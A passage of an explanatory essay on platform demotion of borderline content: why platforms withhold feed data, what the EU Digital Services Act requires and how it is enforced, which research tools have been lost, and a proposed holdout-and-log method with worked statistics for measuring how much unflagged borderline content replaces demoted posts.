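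Privacy is a stronger argument, but platforms have used it broadly. Scientific American's *How Facebook Hinders Misinformation Research*, written by researchers whose accounts Facebook had suspended, recounts that the German group AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram in 2021 after Facebook raised privacy concerns. The study used data from volunteers, but a volunteer's feed also contains posts from friends who never agreed to take part, and a viewing history can reveal someone's illness or politics. Platforms therefore have good reason to keep individual feeds in a secure system, but they could still release a percentage calculated from the feeds of a million people.

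Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) proposed a way around this in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. Governments would ask companies to study harmful content using the same kind of experiments they already run on users to improve their recommenders. The companies would share the effects without revealing the algorithm's design or anyone's data. Knott and colleagues chose terrorist and violent extremist content for the first test, and the New Zealand government invited one company to take part.

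Fear of litigation may be another reason, though platforms don't mention it. School districts and states are using Meta's internal research against it in court, and a company that never measures σ avoids the risk of having to hand over an awkward result. This is speculation about motive, but if it is right, voluntary publication is unlikely to be enough.

### What European law has opened up

When a platform demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell the author and give reasons. The platform must also send those reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

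Whether a platform must notify authors when it demotes borderline content may be unclear, because such content breaks no rule. The platform could argue that it is only ranking these posts, as it ranks everything, and doesn't have to notify anyone. An author could reply that published guidelines on demotion are part of the terms. Even where a notice is clearly due, it covers only the first item in the table of needed data and leaves out how many viewers the post lost and what they saw instead.

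The act places more duties on very large platforms, a group that has included Reddit since August 2026. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, they must undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators, and assess and take steps to reduce the risks those algorithms create for matters such as public health, elections and children. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. This feed can't serve as a comparison for measuring σ, because a platform may demote the same posts in both feeds, and the rest of the ranking also differs.

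The resulting reports are long but contain little about what replaces demoted posts. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, built a searchable library of them and compared 12 services on four subjects: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. They found that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. For instance, TikTok disclosed that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. Similarly, a count of demoted posts doesn't show whether those were all the borderline posts.

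Campaigners have sometimes asked for figures that wouldn't show what replaced demoted posts. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023) lists questions for platforms to answer in these reports. One is what proportion of recommended content the platform's own system had flagged as borderline. If the platform demoted everything it flagged, the answer would be close to zero, however much similar unflagged content had taken its place. A more useful question on the list is when a platform changes its threshold for particular events.

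Researchers can also request internal data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks, among other things, that they need the data to study a risk covered by the act. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The system opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported on 20 May that no researcher had yet obtained data through the system.

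Ireland's regulator matters most because most of the very large platforms have their European base there. In an undated 2026 note, the law firm Matheson wrote that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application.

Researchers studying replacement may not know to ask for data that platforms leave out of their published catalogues. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that because the act never defines "data", companies can narrow the term to aggregated, predefined sets. A table of average views per category would satisfy that reading but wouldn't show which post replaced which. The platform may also never have stored what would have ranked next. Researchers could ask for the results of a holdout test that a company had already run, but their right to data doesn't let them order a new one.

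The Commission has more power than researchers and has begun to use it. It fined X in its first non-compliance decision, which dealt partly with researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported. In November, it preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the act. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the Commission told the company to change its For You feed.

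A case against Meta could set a more useful precedent, although it concerns scam advertisements. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, the European Commission faulted Meta for not properly assessing the likelihood and severity of the risk from these advertisements. If the Commission maintains that view after Meta replies, it could make the same complaint about a platform that relies on demotion to reduce a risk but has never checked what replaces the demoted posts.

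### Published code and lost tools

Twitter, now X, released much of the code for its For You feed in March 2023 and code for a rebuilt system in January 2026. Such code can show that a demotion exists and at what stage the software applies it, which helps outsiders check a company's description of its own system.

Outsiders can't tell from the code Twitter published in 2023 what replaced a demoted post. Twitter withheld its trained models, the data it had used to train them, and some code that it said would help bad actors. The order of a feed depends on those models' predictions for a particular viewer and on all the other posts available at that moment, and outsiders have neither. They also can't easily confirm that the platform is running the published code.

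Meanwhile, researchers have lost several older sources. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking engagement with public posts on Facebook and Instagram. US Senator Edward Markey called it disappointing that Meta chose not to repeat its 2020 research for the 2024 election. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that since 2022 Meta hadn't updated the dataset of links they used, and that X and Reddit had also become less open.

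None of these sources recorded what each person's feed contained. CrowdTangle's figures and the counts of shared links on Twitter and Reddit measured what people did with posts, which is only loosely connected to what the platforms recommended. Meta's dataset of links did include views, but only as totals for many users, so it couldn't show which post had replaced another. Losing these sources makes signs of replacement harder to spot, but restoring them wouldn't reveal σ.

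### A workable test

A platform could measure σ directly. It would choose a small random group of adult users, the holdout group, and switch demotion off for them. A second random group would keep it. Let F₀ and U₀ be the shares of views that go to flagged and to unflagged borderline content in the holdout group, and F₁ and U₁ the same shares in the group with demotion. Then

σ = (U₁ − U₀) / (F₀ − F₁)

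The denominator of the formula is the exposure that demotion freed, and the numerator is how much of it went to unflagged borderline content. The platform's logs supply F₀ and F₁ if the classifier keeps scoring posts for the holdout group. They can't supply U₀ and U₁, which measure exposure to borderline posts the classifier missed. To estimate those, independent raters would have to judge a random sample of unflagged posts from each group, using a written definition of borderline content. The raters shouldn't know which group a post came from or how the classifier scored it.

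In the figures from the start of this section, flagged content receives 8% of views in the holdout group and 2.4% in the other, while raters put unflagged borderline content at 12% and 13.4%. Dividing the 1.4-point rise in unflagged content by the 5.6-point fall in flagged content gives σ = 0.25. If the raters judged 10,000 posts per group, each seen by a different person, the margin of error would be about 0.16 either way, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.09 and 0.41. Halving the margin would take 40,000 posts per group.

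If the platform logs what would have ranked next, measuring the replacements takes far fewer ratings. Suppose a viewer's first five posts would have been A, B, C, D and E without demotion. The platform demotes B and D, so the viewer sees A, C, E and two replacements, F and G. Raters need to judge only the replacements, and σ is the share of those that are borderline. With 1,000 ratings and a σ of 0.25, the margin of error would be under 0.03. The margin is smaller because raters no longer spend most of their time on posts that would have been in the feed anyway.

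This method requires some extra computing. If a platform excludes posts before ranking, as Meta does with posts that violate its recommendation guidelines, its software would have to score the excluded posts too and build a second list that nobody sees.

The log shows which posts move up immediately. The holdout comparison, run for a couple of months, also includes what happens as people's viewing histories change and the recommender learns from them. If the log gave 0.25 and the holdout comparison rose to 0.40, viewers who had received similar replacements would probably be getting still more of them. The platform should report both results separately for the people who would have seen the most flagged content.

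One objection to a holdout group is that its members would see posts the platform considers harmful. The log doesn't require a holdout, because it leaves everyone's feed unchanged. For the longer comparison, a platform could keep demoting the most dangerous material, such as phony cures, for both groups and limit the holdout to less risky categories. The resulting σ would apply only to those categories.

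The raters could apply two definitions of borderline content, the platform's own and a broader one. If σ was low under the first and high under the second, the classifier would be working as intended and the disagreement would be about the platform's definition. The raters should also judge some of the flagged posts to measure the classifier's precision, because total borderline exposure rises only if σ is greater than that precision.

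To publish the result, a company would need to release little more than the four percentages, the number of ratings, the definitions and the dates. It would have to repeat the test regularly, because a single measurement of σ would go out of date as the platform changed. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate the 2020 experiments, because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since then.

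Neither method would detect creators who rework their posts to avoid the classifier, because both groups of viewers would be choosing from the same reworked posts. To study this, a platform could introduce a new demotion in some languages several months before others. Raters could then check whether creators in the first languages began uploading more posts that narrowly avoided being flagged.
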